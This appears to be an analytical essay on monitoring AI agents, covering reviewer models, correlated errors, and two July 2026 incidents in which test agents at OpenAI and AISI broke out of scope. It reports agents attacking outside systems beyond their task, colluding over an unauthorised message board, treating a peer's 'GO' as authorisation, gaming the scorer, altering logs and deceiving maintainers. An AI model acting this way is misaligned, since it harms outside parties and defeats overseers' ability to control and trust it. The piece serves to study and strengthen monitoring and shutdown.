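By default, Claude Code uses Claude Sonnet 5 to review a Claude agent's work, though Anthropic now lets users choose another model. OpenAI launched Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewing Codex. A reviewer from the same model family may share the agent's blind spots, but it has a different job. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval request as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The reviewer also judges the action in a separate context, which should reduce self-attribution bias.

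Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Kim and colleagues compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong. The figure was 99.87% for two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer test. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

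A tripwire can block an action when any reviewer objects, rather than waiting for a majority, so only one model has to notice the danger. But the false alarms add up, and three reviewers that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block as many as 1.2%. Models may also share errors at a different rate when reviewing commands than when answering exam questions.

The most relevant miss rate for a coding agent's reviewer is how often it misses harmful actions that this agent actually chose. Anthropic's 17% estimates this rate for the models it tested, because the 52 actions came from real Claude sessions. The figure already reflects any blind spots that led Claude to take those actions and the reviewer to allow them. Synthetic cases can leave out such blind spots, since the agent might never have chosen those actions and the reviewer may find them easy to recognise. Anthropic's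 miss rate on synthetic attempts to send data out is lower, at 5.7%, but those cases also involved a different kind of harm, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure how much the models' errors overlap.

These figures also don't show whether a reviewer from another model family would have caught more of the 52. A fair test would give both reviewers the same real actions and information, and compare them at the same false alarm rate. The choice of model would matter even with better information. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a report of a command's effects lowered the harm rate from 17.6% to 7.8% with their main reviewer. With a weaker reviewer, the same report prevented many false alarms, but the harm rate was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it.

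## Two incidents of July 2026 and the missing alarms

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Later that month, agents in a similar test at AISI tried to deceive members of the public and get malicious code into open-source software. In both cases, no monitor was following the agents' work as it happened, and staff found out days later from general security alerts.

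### The warnings before the breach

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its incident. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

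The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice the misuse.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training runs | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network during an ExploitGym run | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
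| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service, which they had already taken over | An alert led OpenAI to take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert reported |
| July 10 | Found and shared working credentials for Hugging Face accounts | No alert reported |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | No alert reported |
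| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool flagged unusual account activity; OpenAI began stopping the runs |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach. The responders traced it to the right test and discovered that agents were using the package service as a message board. The failure was in deciding what to do next, not in detection.

OpenAI responded much more forcefully on July 5, revoking the agents' credentials and blocking the routes they had used. But early on July 8, hours after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet. In a Simplex system, handing control back after a bad upgrade invites the same failure, and something similar happened here. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the agents still tended to look for a way out, and the tests still gave them a reason to.

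According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 alert didn't know about the message board. The internal team had seen an agent use one in May, and the June responders had found one too.

The training records also contained a slower warning. OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning and found that, during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly probed infrastructure they weren't supposed to touch. Serious forms of unauthorised communication had also become more common. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped agents finish their tasks. A monitor that judges one session at a time could easily miss such a trend.

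Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. It took OpenAI a week to learn that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while investigating the previous day's alert.

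That alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This brought the agents closer to the system meant to monitor them, though OpenAI doesn't report any interference with it.

### Agents that refused and agents that joined

The agents' reasoning is useful evidence about self-monitoring because many of them considered whether to take part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

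About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about the automated scorer, not to find answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their results.

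Some agents recognised the activity as wrong and withdrew. One called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote that it wouldn't take part. Others had the same doubt but continued. One acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure exceeded its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These agents judged the action correctly and took it anyway. This failure differs from self-attribution bias, in which a model judges its own action too leniently. A self-check can stop an agent only if the agent obeys it, and here the goal that led the agents to attack also gave them a reason to ignore the check.

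Other agents could also undermine the check. One agent paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A formal rule could have rejected that approval if ordinary code had verified who sent it.

The agents restrained themselves more successfully on narrower questions. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, another objected, and the first dropped the idea. A third agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using the stolen credentials. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This may have limited the damage, but it was another drastic step that no human had authorised.

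None of the agents tried to alert a person, and Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its job, and another noted that there was no user to tell. A reporting tool would at least have given them a way to alert someone, and the experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that agents can be trained to use one.

The 90% figure requires caution, partly because the 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The others may have solved their tasks or never found the board, so their absence doesn't show restraint. The agents that did join had already used an unauthorised channel, and they influenced one another, so their 533 decisions are much weaker evidence than 533 independent ones would be. It's unclear how many had doubts before joining, because the investigators checked only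 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood they were out of bounds.

But a refusal stops only the agent that refuses. Suppose 700 agents each had an independent 99% chance of declining. The chance that all of them declined would be

$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.09\%.$$

With this many agents, self-monitoring has to be extremely reliable to prevent an attack that one agent can start.

Some of the trouble was also predictable from the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and some of these were probably impossible. Unsolved problems made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have identified these problems before the test and monitored the agents working on them more closely. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping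 safely, which would give agents a better option than failing or cheating.

### The monitors that did not run

OpenAI already had models monitoring its agents' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of the company's internal use of coding agents. Neither these monitors nor Codex's Auto-review was running on the tests in this incident.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards. A filter that blocks cyber requests would make a model look less capable than it is, and a reviewer that blocks commands could also distort the results. But a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't interfere with the test unless someone acts on the alarm. OpenAI could have let agents attack their assigned targets freely while checking that they attacked nothing else.

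After the incident, OpenAI ran its safeguards on the recorded sessions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This is plausible, partly because the agents were so open in their reasoning. They described their attempts to cheat in plain terms, and Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that they tried to disguise their chains of thought. There were also many chances to catch them. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, about two days before the breach, 53 agents had posted there. Even a monitor that missed 90% of them, with independent errors, would have raised at least one alarm with probability

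$$1 - 0.9^{53} \approx 99.6\%.$$

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since most of the agents were copies of one model, but the monitor needed to catch only one of them.

The retrospective test is much weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, so it's unclear how many harmless agents the monitor would have flagged. The METR and Redwood investigation didn't cover how well safeguards work, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

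A stronger test would fix the monitor and its alarm threshold, then run it on incidents not used to develop it and on many ordinary sessions to measure false alarms. Even a good result might not last, because AISI has found that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

Paging someone earlier might not have stopped the attack either. People had responded to an alert on June 27 and let the run continue. A chain-of-thought monitor might have changed that decision by showing them what the agents intended, which a report of network scanning doesn't show. But someone would still have had to decide to stop the run.

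Prevention would have helped too. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products cut the rate at which agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. The same reduction among the 700 attackers would have left about seven. The real number might have been lower, since many agents joined only after others had made progress, but it's hard to be confident that it would have been zero.

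### Whether the records can be trusted

A monitor can also fail because its evidence is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The changes they found were small tests meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Which record the monitors read matters for the retrospective test, because a monitor that reads an altered record may approve an action that never happened and miss the one that did.

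The transcripts still contained the agents' reasoning and the steps they had taken to prepare the changes, so a monitor could have noticed the tampering even if it couldn't trust every recorded result. It would be safer to compare the transcript with a second record that the agent can't change, such as a log kept by the service that receives each request. A mismatch between the two could also serve as a tripwire.

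The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. An early search for deception also missed the altered records, which the team found later.

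They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but said they might not have been able to tell. Their main findings are still credible because they read selected passages themselves and traced messages back to the agents that wrote them. Lies would be harder to detect in a live monitor, which has to give its verdict before anyone can spend days checking it.

### Three days at AISI

AISI's test was much smaller. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, where agents had to solve a security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs.

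Seventeen of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are a weak guide to other settings because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind.

In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer, who recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

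The agents didn't escape from their sandbox, so an alarm on its boundary would have had nothing to detect. AISI noticed the activity on July 28 because general network monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer. That alarm responded to the way data was leaving, not to the attempts to deceive people, so an agent that did the same things over ordinary connections might not have triggered it.

The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI gives the same account of the response.

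The case is less clear as evidence about self-monitoring. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model realised it was dealing with real people. If it believed they were part of the simulation, it could have checked its actions honestly and still approved them. Nobody had told it to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. But the faulty prompts can't explain all of the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

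### Four places where an alarm can fail

An alarm prevents harm only if a monitor covers the activity, detects the problem, gets the warning to someone who can act on it, and that person stops the agent in time. Call these events $C$, $D$, $E$ and $S$. The probability that all four happen is

$$P(C)\,P(D \mid C)\,P(E \mid C, D)\,P(S \mid C, D, E).$$

If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, the whole chain works about 66% of the time. Raising detection alone to 99% brings this to only 72%. If the monitor isn't running, the chain fails regardless of the other three steps.

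Monitoring coverage failed in both incidents. Each organisation was watching less closely in the tests that gave capable models the most freedom. OpenAI had suitable monitors but had focused its monitoring mainly on internal coding and didn't run them on these tests. AISI hadn't built a suitable monitor. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

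Those gaps make detection harder to assess. General security tools raised alarms about activity inside OpenAI on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but OpenAI reports no alarms from the period when agents were breaking into Hugging Face. The tools were designed to protect OpenAI's own systems. An attack on someone else can look like ordinary outgoing traffic, especially when each request is valid, as the delete command was in the PocketOS case.

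At OpenAI, word of the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed to know. Alerts about a strange message, a network scan and a broken package service could each look like a minor technical problem, but together they showed agents repeatedly crossing the same boundary. OpenAI now lists unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary among the signs that may require escalation. At AISI, the alert quickly reached the team running the test, which could recognise what the agents were doing.

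The last step depends on authority as well as speed. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear who could have overruled the advice to continue on June 27. The company now promises to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The decision to restart matters just as much, since OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July and then restarted them too soon.

Developers also need to know what is running in order to stop it. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the research model's family, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version that was still in use. AISI had only 122 runs to deal with, which probably helps explain why it acted so much faster.

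### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for tests and reinforcement learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless they can show that it is unnecessary. This default is fail-safe, like the railway's red signal, and suits a test well because pausing one is usually harmless.

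A simple calculation shows why the default should favour pausing. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is real, $L$ the loss that a pause would prevent and $K$ the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile when

$$pL > K, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{K}{L}.$$

If a missed incident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a pause, staff should pause even when the alert has only a 0.2% chance of being real. People who decide by asking whether an attack is likely will often continue when they should stop.

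The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and a network scan like the one on June 27 might not have qualified. OpenAI is still working out the severity levels. If false alarms are frequent, responders could start declaring alerts false too quickly.

Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so a pause could come up to an hour after detection. On July 11, agents were sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its live systems. The rule could have worked well if the monitor had raised the alarm a day earlier, as OpenAI believes it would have, but not if the first alarm had come with the breach.

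AISI is introducing monitoring that is quicker in principle, since it follows a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. AISI will also require a justification for giving agents internet access. In October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the remaining work. Anthropic, which had incidents in its own external tests, has taken a similar approach. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a classifier that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a human reviewer.

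| Remedy | Who or what intervenes | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity | Attacks that build up over hours or days | Too slow for a single harmful action |
| AISI's real-time monitoring | The monitor can block an action | Actions clearly outside the test's scope | The boundary between allowed and forbidden hacking may be unclear |
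| Anthropic's classifier | The software can block the action and end the task | Attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access | A false alarm can spoil a legitimate test |

Blocking and pausing work best together. An agent that keeps running after a block can try again, and in OpenAI's case it could also have passed what it learned to hundreds of others. Pausing only that agent would have left the others running with whatever it had already shared. To contain a group, responders need to be able to stop every agent that shares a communication channel and then close the channel.

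OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company by task, agent or type of workload. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. Automatic shutdown wouldn't have to wait for a human decision, but a false alarm could end thousands of runs at once. For tests of hacking ability, that risk seems acceptable as long as the agents can't reach the shutdown system or the records it depends on.
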